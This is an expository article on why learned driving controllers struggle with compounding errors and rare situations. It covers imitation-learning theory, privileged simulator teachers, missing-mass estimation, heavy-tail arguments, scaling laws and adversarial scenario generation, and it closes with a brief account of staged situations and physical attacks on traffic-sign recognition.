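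DAgger's second step is awkward with a real car, because an unfinished policy has to drive into its own mistakes and the expert has to say how they would steer without feeling the car respond. In a simulator, a program can take the expert's place. Even there, DAgger corrects only the mistakes that the policy makes during its training drives, so it will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million kilometres.

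In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo reported that copying about 30 million examples of expert driving wasn't enough to train their network, ChauffeurNet. They altered the recordings to create examples of recovering from errors without anyone having to drive badly. They shifted the car off its line partway through and gave the network a smooth path back as the right answer. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and extra terms in the training objective penalised those events. But the other vehicles in an altered recording move as they did originally, even if the shifted car is in their way, and the network was trained only on the kinds of disturbance that its designers thought of.

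### When plain copying is enough

For over a decade, the εT² bound was the usual argument against plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic about how much data copying requires. They analyse a policy trained with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over all examples, where p is the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. Many systems already use it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy falls short of the expert's total reward by no more than

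8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded drives, R is the largest total reward a drive can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear, so longer drives need no more recordings if R stays fixed. If R grows in proportion to the length of the drive, drives twice as long need twice as many recordings, compared with four times as many under the older analysis.

The proof considers whole drives instead of single decisions. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in the same situations the expert would have been in. The chance that they disagree at some point in a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so engineers can estimate it from the expert's recordings alone. A policy with a given ε can still do as badly as Ross and Bagnell said, but under the right conditions, training on the same number of longer drives produces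 a smaller ε.

Those conditions are that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters throughout the drive. Nearly all driving networks meet the second condition, but the first is much more doubtful. The quadratic growth can return if even the best policy the network can represent disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per decision. It can also return if the expert is inconsistent, and a fleet's recordings come from many drivers with different habits.

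The formula also gives no useful guarantee for a real network. A network with ten million parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has 2 to the power of 80 million possible settings. The bound is informative only when it is below R, which for this network takes about 440 million recorded drives.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training one network to copy an expert network of the same design, which guarantees that the copy can represent the expert. On a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying noticeably worse, and in a simple car-racing task they made it only slightly worse. In a task of closing nested brackets, performance fell as the sequences got longer, because they needed a more complicated expert.

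Online correction still has some advantages in this theory. The paper constructs a case where the expert's first move is very complicated but recovering from a poor one is simple. Plain copying needs ever more recordings as the first move gets more complicated, while DAgger can learn the recovery even if its first move is poor. Driving may well have milder versions of this. For example, a skilled driver's exact line into a roundabout is hard to copy, but steering back to the middle of the lane is easy.

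### Why steering is harder to copy than a menu choice

The chance of disagreement is a useful measure when actions are discrete, like moves in a game, but steering angles vary continuously. A learner that turns the wheel 2.01 degrees where the expert turned it 2.00 counts as wrong, and this will happen at almost every step, so a bound based on exact agreement is uninformative. It matters more whether such small errors die out or grow. If each decision adds a new error of 1 centimetre while the existing deviation shrinks by 5 per cent, the car never strays more than 20 centimetres. If deviations instead grow by 5 per cent per decision, a single 1-centimetre error becomes 1.3 metres after 100 decisions.

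*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow even in stable systems, where disturbances fade exponentially by themselves, and even when the expert is smooth and perfectly consistent. In some of these cases, any smooth, consistent policy learned only from the expert's recordings has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, compared with its error on those recordings. Changing the training method doesn't help if the resulting policy is still smooth and consistent.

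The argument involves two hypothetical vehicles that respond differently to their controls. Each has an expert whose corrections steady that vehicle but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are too limited to show which vehicle the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. Any smooth policy that copies the recordings well makes one of the two vehicles unstable. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, policies trained to copy the expert with a squared-error loss performed badly. Applying no control, or random control, produced larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy.

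*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies. One is to collect recordings that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The other is action chunking, in which the policy picks a sequence of several actions and carries out all of them before it takes in a new observation. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better in the simulation, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further.

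On a street, chunking delays the car's response to anything new. With chunks of eight actions at ten a second, the delay could be as long as 0.8 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels almost 9 metres in that time. A controller that plans several seconds ahead but replaces its plan every tenth of a second isn't chunking in this sense, because it carries out only the start of each plan.

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues | Driving |
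|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The learner can match them exactly | Continuous, so small errors always remain | Steering is continuous; "go or wait" is close to a discrete choice |
| Expert | Among the policies the network can represent | Smooth and consistent | Many people with different habits, who may use cues the network lacks |
| Vehicle's response to the controls | Need not be known | Unknown to the learner | Well understood for the car, much less so for other road users |
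| Effect of a longer drive | None, if the total reward has a ceiling | Error can grow exponentially | Depends on how far an error takes the car from its recordings |

Steering fits the continuous theory better. But the exponential result depends on the learner not knowing how the vehicle responds, and engineers know a lot about how a car responds to steering. Human drivers also constantly drift within their lanes and correct themselves, so recordings of lane keeping are fairly spread out. That probably explains why copied policies hold a lane as well as they do. Recordings of near-collisions are sparse and clustered because good drivers avoid them, and neither theory gives any guarantee for those situations. The exponential result should also be read with caution, because the walking figure's joints take continuous commands and it did no worse on longer walks.

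### When a visible world behaves as if partly hidden

Compounding error arises because the policy's own actions change the situations it meets. Limited training causes a different problem in situations the policy didn't bring about, even if its sensors detect everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with a construction called the epistemic POMDP.

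A Markov decision process (MDP) is a world in which nothing is hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent has trained on data D from part of an MDP, M. Many different MDPs would fit D but differ elsewhere. For example, a car might meet a kind of road sign that was not in its training data. The camera image is clear, but the sign gives the car priority in only some of the MDPs that fit D.

Let P(M | D) be the probability of each world given the training data. At the start of each drive, draw one world M from this distribution, keep it fixed until the end, and don't tell the agent which one it is. The full state is now the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state, and the agent observes only s. The transition rule is

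T((M, s), a, (M′, s′)) = T_M(s, a, s′) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise.

This is a POMDP whose hidden state is the identity of the world. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in it equals the return to expect on test, given the training data:

J_POMDP(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The proof takes only a few lines because both sides average the same quantity over the same distribution. It assumes that the starting probabilities for the possible worlds were right, which nobody can check for real streets. The result still changes what counts as a good policy, because the best policy for new streets has to allow for the possibility that part of what was learned from the training streets is wrong, which the best policy for the training streets does not.

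One experiment resembles ordinary image recognition. An agent saw a picture of an item of clothing and had to name its type, choosing from ten labels. A right answer ended the episode. A wrong one brought a penalty of 1, and the agent could then try again on the same picture, up to 20 times. The agent learned by reinforcement learning on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either gave the right label at once or kept repeating the same wrong one. Training had never rewarded it for changing its answer, since the best policy for known pictures is to name each one correctly the first time.

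Two variants did as well as the original agent on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first wrong answer, and the other worked down its list of labels from the most to the least likely. Suppose the first guess is right 90 per cent of the time. Repeating a wrong guess 20 times then gives an average penalty of 2 per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the penalty to about 0.9, and working down the list reduces it to 0.1 if the second choice is always right. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses can't rule out any labels, so it should deliberately vary its answer. If two labels have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, its best strategy is to give the likelier one two-thirds of the time.

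A controller with this fault would keep trying the same manoeuvre at a barrier it had misread, even though each failure was evidence of the mistake. The theory also explains why a sensible response to uncertainty can look wrong to a driver who knows what the sign means. If the unfamiliar sign gives the car priority, the car should carry on, and if it doesn't, the car should stop. Slowing to a crawl for a better look is not the best action in either case, but it may have the highest expected reward when the car can't tell which case it is in. Training a policy only to maximise reward on its training streets does not encourage this behaviour.

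As a partial remedy, the same researchers trained four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing. The combined policy can still choose an action if any of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, it did better than a standard method on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method got worse on new mazes the longer it trained, and ended up worse than the untrained policy it had started from. The researchers concede that four policies only crudely represent all the possible worlds consistent with a driving fleet's data.

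### A teacher that knows too much

Many research controllers learn in a simulator from a computer program that acts as the expert. The program reads the position and speed of everything directly from the simulator, so it drives well without interpreting images. A student network, which gets only simulated sensor data, learns to copy it. Researchers call this learning by cheating. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) argue in *LEAD* that the expert's access to this extra information causes the student to learn bad habits.

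Suppose the teacher brakes for the one van in 1,000 that hides a person. Nothing in the student's images distinguishes that van from the others, so the student will learn either to drive past every van or to associate braking with some incidental feature of that scene. The student can also go wrong by misjudging a speed that the teacher knows exactly. A teacher that needs 4.1 seconds to turn across the road can safely go ahead of an oncoming car 60 metres away at 50 km/h, because that car takes 4.3 seconds to arrive. A student that mistakes 55 km/h for 50 makes the same turn, but the car arrives after 3.9 seconds, before the turn is finished.

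Nguyen and colleagues therefore restricted an existing rule-based teacher to what its student could reasonably detect. The new teacher ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, allowing for weather and time of day. It brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on a precise forecast of a collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path. The researchers did not change the student's design or the amount of training data.

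The students drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two sets of routes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 of about 150 metres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The restricted teacher raised the student's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on the long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on the short ones. Each figure is the average of three separately trained students. On the long routes, their scores varied by about 4 points with the old teacher and 1.5 with the restricted one, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The restriction hardly changed the teacher's own driving score.

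Taking hidden pedestrians out of the teacher's view stops the unexplained braking, but it doesn't by itself teach the student to be careful near parked vans. For that, the teacher has to slow down wherever someone might be hidden, consistently enough for the student to connect the precaution with the van. Human teachers have private knowledge too. A driver may slow down because she remembers a school round the corner, while the camera records only an empty street. Her memory can't be removed the way a hidden pedestrian can be removed from the teacher's view, and the paper leaves open whether the same remedy works for human demonstrations.

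A simulator's complete data about a scene can also help if engineers use it as training targets instead of as input to the teacher. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap*, trained a camera-based network to predict the car's path, as well as where nearby road users were, which of them mattered and how they would move. The simulator supplied the targets during training only. The average error at the end of the predicted path fell from 1.82 metres to 1.22. A network of the same design trained without the extra targets had an error of 1.72 metres, so the targets account for most of the improvement. Models that received exact positions as an input still did better. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether the network would also make fewer compounding errors.

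### Steering for the navigation target

With the better teacher, the student still had two obvious faults, even in clear weather and light traffic. It received its route one target point at a time. If the next point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply toward it regardless of traffic, and it did the same if the point was inside an obstacle.

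Bernhard Jaeger, Kashyap Chitta and Andreas Geiger identified this habit in 2023, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. During training the car is always on its route, so steering towards the point predicts the teacher's steering very well, much as the brake light predicted braking in de Haan and colleagues' example. The shortcut also helps when a small error takes the car off course, because heading for the point brings it back. This partly hides the student's compounding errors.

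Researchers had commonly attributed the habit to a weak internal description of the scene, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted when they improved the description. They blame the way the network received the target. A single point doesn't specify a manoeuvre across several lanes. The point also entered the network at a late, narrow stage, where it could dominate the steering while the surroundings had little influence. That stage affected steering but not speed, so a car that was off its route could turn sharply towards the point at a speed chosen for driving straight on.

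They removed the late stage and fed in the target alongside the description of the scene. Later they supplied the previous, current and next points together. Finally, they trained the new design on 73 hours of driving instead of 40, with more sensors.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher and student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restricted teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target supplied earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
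| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data and sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| The restricted teacher itself | 73 | 96.8 |

Collisions and most other infractions became less common over the first three changes, but the car left its route more often because the weakened shortcut no longer corrected its errors by pulling it back towards the target. The paper attributes much of the remaining gap between student and teacher to compounding error and the inability to recover from it, which better demonstrations alone can't fix.

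A score of 95 also overstates how well the student drives, because an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly. The student drove only 87 per cent of the short routes without an infraction, compared with 97 per cent for the teacher. Another test uses routes averaging 12 kilometres, each with roughly 100 difficult scenarios. If the student handled each scenario independently with an 87 per cent chance of success, it would complete such a route without an infraction less than once in a million attempts. The student scored 4.0 on these longer routes, on a scale adjusted for distance, when its training data excluded the town used for the test. Adding that town to the training data raised the score to 14.7, while the original rule-based teacher scored 58.5.

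### Reinforcement learning and its simulator

Reinforcement learning deals with compounding error more directly than copying an expert does. The policy drives during training, so it learns from the situations its own errors create, and no expert has to supply the right action in each one.

Two papers from 2025 show how well reinforcement learning can train a driving policy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without any human examples. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *CaRL*, by Jaeger and colleagues, used a simple reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completed. It scored 64 on Longest6 v2, better than earlier reinforcement-learning methods with more elaborate rewards.

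Both policies get the positions and speeds of other road users from the simulator. To drive a real car, they would need either a perception system, with its errors, or a student trained to copy them, which would bring back the problem of the overinformed teacher. *CaRL*'s 64 is barely above the 62 that the best student in *LEAD* achieved from simulated sensor data. The 17.5 years are also years of simulated traffic. In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the same careful policy, so they don't get distracted as human drivers do.

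A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator adapts to everything in it, including its mistakes. Suppose every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, the car passes parked vans with a gap of 2 metres, and the reward favours progress. By the stopping calculation for hidden pedestrians, the policy can pass a van at up to 32 mph without ever hitting anyone, so training will push it towards that speed if the speed limit allows. To avoid hitting a child who runs out at 3 m/s, it would have to stay below 11 mph. More training in the same simulator would only reinforce the higher speed.

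## Preparing for situations that the data do not contain

In the simulator just described, every pedestrian walks, and an engineer who noticed this could make some of them run. Engineers can't make the same kind of correction for a situation that no one has recorded or imagined. But they can estimate how often such situations will occur by counting the unusual events their cars have already encountered.

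### Estimating how much is still unseen

Imagine a fleet that has logged 1,000,000 unusual events. Engineers sort them into kinds, such as "mattress in the lane" or "horse on a motorway", and find that 20,000 kinds have come up exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is then about

20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 per cent.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see why it works, we can remove one event from the log and treat it as the next event. It is of a new kind only if nothing else in the log matches it, which is true of 20,000 of the 1,000,000 events.

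The algebra gives the same answer. Let p_k be the probability that an unusual event is of kind k. The chance that kind k is still missing after n events is (1 − p_k)ⁿ, so the expected unseen share is

U(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ, summed over all kinds k.

The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n + 1 events is (n + 1) Σ p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ, which equals (n + 1) U(n). The number of kinds seen once divided by the number of events therefore estimates the unseen share.

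The calculation assumes that events are independent and that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. A fleet breaks both assumptions. If a storm floods a street and 100 cars encounter the water that evening, the log records that one flood 100 times. This kind of event then no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate is too low. Moving to a new city changes the mixture of events.

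Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method, however much data it has, can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples, although the unseen share is 40 per cent larger in one than in the other. These distributions have light tails, meaning that rare kinds become rarer very quickly. With a heavy tail, where rare kinds are numerous, the Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate as data accumulate.

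### How slowly the unseen share falls

Suppose the k-th most common kind has probability c/k², where c is a constant. After n events, the fleet has probably met every kind that it would expect to meet at least once, which means every kind up to about k = √(cn). The remaining kinds have a combined probability of about

c/√(cn) = √(c/n).

The unseen share is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many events. To get from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the fleet would need 100 million. By then about 200,000 kinds would have come up exactly once, ten times as many as before, so the engineers' list of oddities would keep growing even as the cars met new ones less often.

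If the probability is proportional to 1/kˢ instead, with s greater than 1, the unseen share falls in proportion to n^−(1 − 1/s). When s is 1.5, reducing the unseen share tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, restate a theorem by Samuel Karlin that makes this precise. They also show how to estimate s from the log, using the fact that the fraction of observed kinds seen only once approaches 1/s. If the fleet has seen 20,000 kinds once, s is about 2 if it has met 40,000 kinds in total, and about 1.5 if it has met 30,000.

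The exponent for real streets is uncertain, and the closest evidence here is about driver behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a power-law curve to recordings of human and automated driving, with an average R² of about 0.97, and finds that it describes rare, dangerous deviations much better than a bell curve does. Under a bell curve, a deviation of more than six standard deviations in one direction has a chance of about one in a billion, so a simulator that uses one will almost never produce such behaviour. But a heavy tail in driver behaviour doesn't establish the exponent for kinds of situation.

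### Why an unseen kind need not be a failure

A controller that has never met a horse on a motorway may still slow down and give it room. The Good–Turing estimate measures how often new kinds turn up, and says nothing about how well the policy handles them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, separate these two quantities by splitting a system's accuracy into a part for situations with enough training examples and a part for the rest. The same split works for failures. If B is the share of poorly covered situations,

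failure rate = (1 − B) × (failure rate on covered situations) + B × (failure rate on the others).

Suppose 2 per cent of unusual events are of new kinds, and the controller mishandles 1 in 1,000 of the familiar events and 1 in 20 of the new ones. Its overall failure rate is about 0.2 per cent, and the new kinds cause half of the failures. Engineers could halve the failures from new kinds by halving the share of events that are new, which takes four times as much data if the exponent is 2 and eight times as much if it is 1.5. They could also do so by making the controller generalise better, without adding any new kinds of event to the data.

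The size of B depends on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. Pal and colleagues tested their measure on wristbands and other worn sensors that recognise activities. In one data set, they first sorted the recordings into 14 activities. When they also distinguished how the sensor was tilted and how vigorously the person moved, the number of kinds rose to 78 and the share with too few examples rose sharply. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure from hospital records, but that is unsurprising with only 275 admissions sorted by a four-digit diagnosis code. A driving engineer must also choose how finely to divide situations. "Object in the road" is a single common kind, but "mattress in the left lane at dusk in rain" may have happened only once. The useful division separates situations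 that call for different actions, which is also the condition for a good representation.

### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Philip Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could prevent engineers from improving a controller in the usual way, by driving, finding failures and fixing them. In slides from the same year, he compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and engineers test it for a billion miles.

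| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds met in testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every fix | Very many | 1.01 million |

In both worlds the engineers meet about 1,000 surprises, but in the world with 100,000 kinds, fixing every one of them achieves almost nothing. The engineers could use the Good–Turing estimate to work out which world they were in. With only 100 kinds, almost no kind would have come up just once, so the estimated unseen share would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99 per cent. Koopman makes every kind equally likely to keep the sum simple. On a real road, some surprises are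 much more common than others, so fixing the common ones first brings large improvements early and smaller ones later.

Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a situation can be new even if everything in it is ordinary. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is waiting to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a construction worker, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. The training data would contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but no fleet can record every combination of familiar things, so the policy has to learn how they affect one another.

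Koopman doubts that anyone will solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future. His argument is strong against a plan to collect every rare situation, but it is weaker as a prediction of how often cars will fail, because he calculates as though fixing one surprise never helps with another. Training on one kind of loose load may well help with others. He also defines any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as something the controller was under-trained on. That definition is too broad, because it would include a collision with a hidden child whom the controller could not have detected with any amount of training.

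### The curse of rarity

Even when a network encounters rare events in training, it has difficulty learning from them, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The training software adjusts the network's parameters by averaging the changes computed from a batch of examples. Most examples of routine driving produce changes that cancel out on average but still vary at random. This random variation obscures the few critical examples that contain almost everything the network could learn about avoiding crashes.

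Suppose one decision in a million is critical and pushes a parameter by 1 in the right direction, while every other decision pushes it by 1 in a random direction. After n decisions, the useful pushes add up to n/1,000,000, and the random ones typically add up to about √n. The two are equal when n is 10¹², which at ten decisions a second is about 28 million hours of driving. Training on the critical decisions alone would remove the random pushes. Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, if critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the adjustment is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the software counted only those examples, or at least a million times when ρ is one in a million.

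The natural remedy is to train on the critical examples, but someone has to identify them. Training requires near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Many moments before a crash are not useful examples, because the danger has not yet begun.

The search is harder because so many factors can vary on a street. A dangerous scene might combine a wet road, low sun, a parked van, a running child, an oncoming cyclist and a car close behind. If each appears in one scene in ten, independently of the others, all six appear together in one scene in a million. A list of 100 such factors contains about 1.2 billion groups of six, and nothing in routine driving shows which groups are dangerous. Statisticians can study rare events by generating them more often and giving each one less weight, but Liu and Feng point out that this method's errors can grow exponentially with the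 number of variables. Most tests that use it therefore cover short scenes with few road users.

Liu and Feng's paper described automated cars as significantly less safe than human drivers. According to Waymo's own crash figures, that is no longer true of its cars. The paper's mathematics doesn't depend on that description, but Waymo's record shows that a learned controller has become much safer on average despite the curse of rarity.

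Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that the random pushes do not fade as the network masters routine driving, because routine driving often has several right answers. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that has learned this perfectly still gets a push one way or the other from each recording. In their model, a rare case with probability p takes about 1/(d p²) training steps to learn, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. A case ten times as rare therefore takes 100 times as long. Combining this with a power-law tail gives much worse figures than the Good–Turing calculation, which requires only that the fleet meet each kind once.

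| Exponent of the tail | Data to cut the unseen share tenfold | Data to cut the unlearned share tenfold in the Mobileye model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The model rules out generalisation by allowing the right answer for each rare case to be chosen at random, so learning one case doesn't help with the next. On a real road, braking for a horse has a lot in common with braking for a cow. The network has a single hidden layer, and the training method doesn't give rare examples extra weight. Both authors also lead Mobileye, which sells an alternative to plain end-to-end imitation. They support the model by saying that the error of language models falls with an exponent below 0.1 as data grow, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 paper is the source of that law,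 fitted an exponent of 0.28 for data. The model is a good argument against adding recordings indiscriminately, but poor evidence for how much data a real controller needs.

### The case for more data

Measurements on driving networks are more encouraging than these models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained networks of different sizes to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path, using a dataset of 500,000 hours of driving. The networks' error fell as a power of the computing used for training, much as it does in language models, and their results in closed-loop simulation also improved.

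The same researchers found that as the computing budget grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If computing is proportional to model size multiplied by data, the two grow with exponents of about 0.6 and 0.4, so with ten times the computing, the best network is about four times as large and uses about two and a half times the data. An engineer can use these exponents to divide a budget between model size and data, but not to predict how quickly failures in rare situations will disappear, because the predicted error is an average over all driving, and a one-in-a-million cue contributes almost nothing to it.

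Yupeng Zheng and colleagues studied rare situations more directly in *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). They used more than 30,000 hours of driving, sorted into 23 types of scenario. Overall performance again followed a power law, but a small increase in the data for an uncommon scenario significantly improved driving in that scenario. They also reported that with enough data the network could handle new combinations of scenes and actions, as Koopman's stop-sign examples require. But any scenario with its own label in a data set is already known and fairly common, so the study doesn't show how the network would handle a type of scenario that appears in the data once or never.

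This result favours collecting data selectively. If a million cars each drive an hour a day, an event that happens once in a million hours occurs about once a day in the fleet. Nobody could store or watch all that video, so software in the car can save a clip when the driver brakes hard, takes over, or does something the network did not predict. After a year the engineers might have 365 examples of an event that a single car would probably never encounter.

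Such a trigger detects only dangers that made somebody react. If a child stands behind a van and doesn't step out, the driver passes without braking and the car saves no clip, even though the driver may have been going too fast. New clips don't always fix the fault either. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### Borrowing general knowledge

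Vision-language models, such as the one Waymo uses for rare scenes, are trained on far more than driving data, so they may recognise a flooded underpass even if no car in the fleet has recorded one. Producing a written explanation can also improve planning. Nvidia reported in 2025 that Alpamayo-R1, which gives a short explanation along with its planned path, planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in challenging cases than a version that produced only a path.

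That comparison shows that the approach helps with difficult recorded scenes, but not how the model would act in a situation absent from both its driving data and its general training, or whether its written explanation is the real cause of its steering. General knowledge also lacks detail that matters for control. A model may have learned from news reports that floodwater is dangerous but be unable to judge from a camera image whether the water ahead is 10 or 50 centimetres deep.

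### Generating the missing situations

If driving data contain too few dangerous situations, engineers can create more in simulation, but they first have to decide which ones. Simulating each type only as often as it occurs on the road would neglect some of the worst. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) illustrates this with US crash statistics. Crashes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions make up only about 2 per cent of the total, but about 3.2 per cent of them are fatal, a much higher proportion than for other types.

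One method trains a second network to make life difficult for the driving policy. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a generator proposes several paths for another car, and the software chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

P(path) × exp(−J/τ).

P(path) is the probability of the path in normal traffic, J is the reward the driving policy would receive if it met that path, and τ controls how strongly the sampling favours difficult cases. The software therefore often selects paths that real drivers might take and that the policy would handle badly. The policy trains against these paths, the generator trains on those the policy still handles badly, and the two steps alternate.

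The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement-learning methods and tested them in five kinds of simulated traffic. Policies trained against generated hazards crashed in 24 per cent of tests on average, compared with 32 per cent for policies trained only on replayed recordings. The researchers also tested the policies on rare, dangerous scenes from real recordings that had not been used in training. When the surrounding traffic could react, the policies trained against generated hazards had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 90 per cent for those trained only on recordings. This is good evidence that practice against generated hazards carries over to some real ones. But the policies trained this way still crashed in 16 per cent of ordinary replayed scenes, so they were far from the standard of a car on the road. They also did not drive from camera images, and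 the generated hazards were all movements of other road users, with no floods or fallen loads.

The paper includes a theorem that gives a minimum for the policy's performance in real traffic. This minimum includes a subtracted penalty that grows with the difference between generated and normal traffic, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a typical γ of 0.99, the penalty exceeds the largest reward the policy could earn unless the divergence is below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for hazards that differ noticeably from normal traffic, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

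*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the general knowledge of Google's Gemini model to create the hazards. During training in the CARLA simulator, Gemini edits the future path of a nearby car to make it more dangerous. In difficult traffic in three simulated towns, the resulting policy crashed in 34 per cent of drives on average, compared with 48 per cent for a policy trained without these edits and 57 per cent for one trained with CAT, an earlier adversarial method. In normal traffic the new policy also crashed in fewer drives than the CAT policy, but in one town it had 11 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.75 for the CAT policy. Each method had only three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. VILTA could also make little use of Gemini's general knowledge, because a fixed rule chose the manoeuvre from a short list that included sudden braking, cutting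 in and U-turns. Gemini could make these manoeuvres more dangerous but could not add other kinds of hazard, such as a ladder falling off a lorry.

World models, learned simulators like the one Tesla trains on its recordings, could remove that restriction. *Think2Drive*, a system surveyed in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), trained a policy to an expert standard largely inside such a model. The test was in a simulator, so the world model had to imitate another program, not a real street. Zeng and Dong describe two common faults of world models, long-horizon drift and hallucination. Because each generated moment becomes the input for the next, small errors build up, as they do in a policy that copies an expert. A pedestrian might disappear behind a van, which would teach the policy that hidden pedestrians are not a danger.

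Realistic video can make these faults hard to notice, and Zeng and Dong warn that better-looking output does not necessarily lead to safer driving. Fleet recordings also contain very few examples of cars entering deep water, so when an engineer generates that scene with a world model trained on them, its prediction of how the car will move is a guess. If the model predicts that the car drives through, the policy will learn to do the same. Generated scenes are therefore most dependable where engineers already understand the physics and only the combination of elements is new.

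### Situations that someone stages

The discussion so far assumes that rare situations arise by chance. If a certain situation occurs once in a billion miles of traffic, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week will meet it about once every four years. But someone who discovers that the controller handles the situation badly can create it the same day, and repeat it with other cars that run the same software. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for this risk, because it assumes that the next event comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, whereas this person chooses the event to exploit a known weakness.

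Staging an unusual situation may take no technical skill. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters repeatedly immobilised robotaxis by placing ordinary objects on them. Researchers have studied subtler interference since at least 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that small changes to a real road sign could make an image-recognition network misread it from a moving car. The network was a research model, so the result did not show whether commercial products had the same weakness.

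Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested commercial sign-recognition systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some altered signs worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but seldom worked on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so a misreading in a few frames does not erase it. The study covered sign recognition in cars with a human driver and did not test how a robotaxi with detailed maps and several types of sensor would respond.

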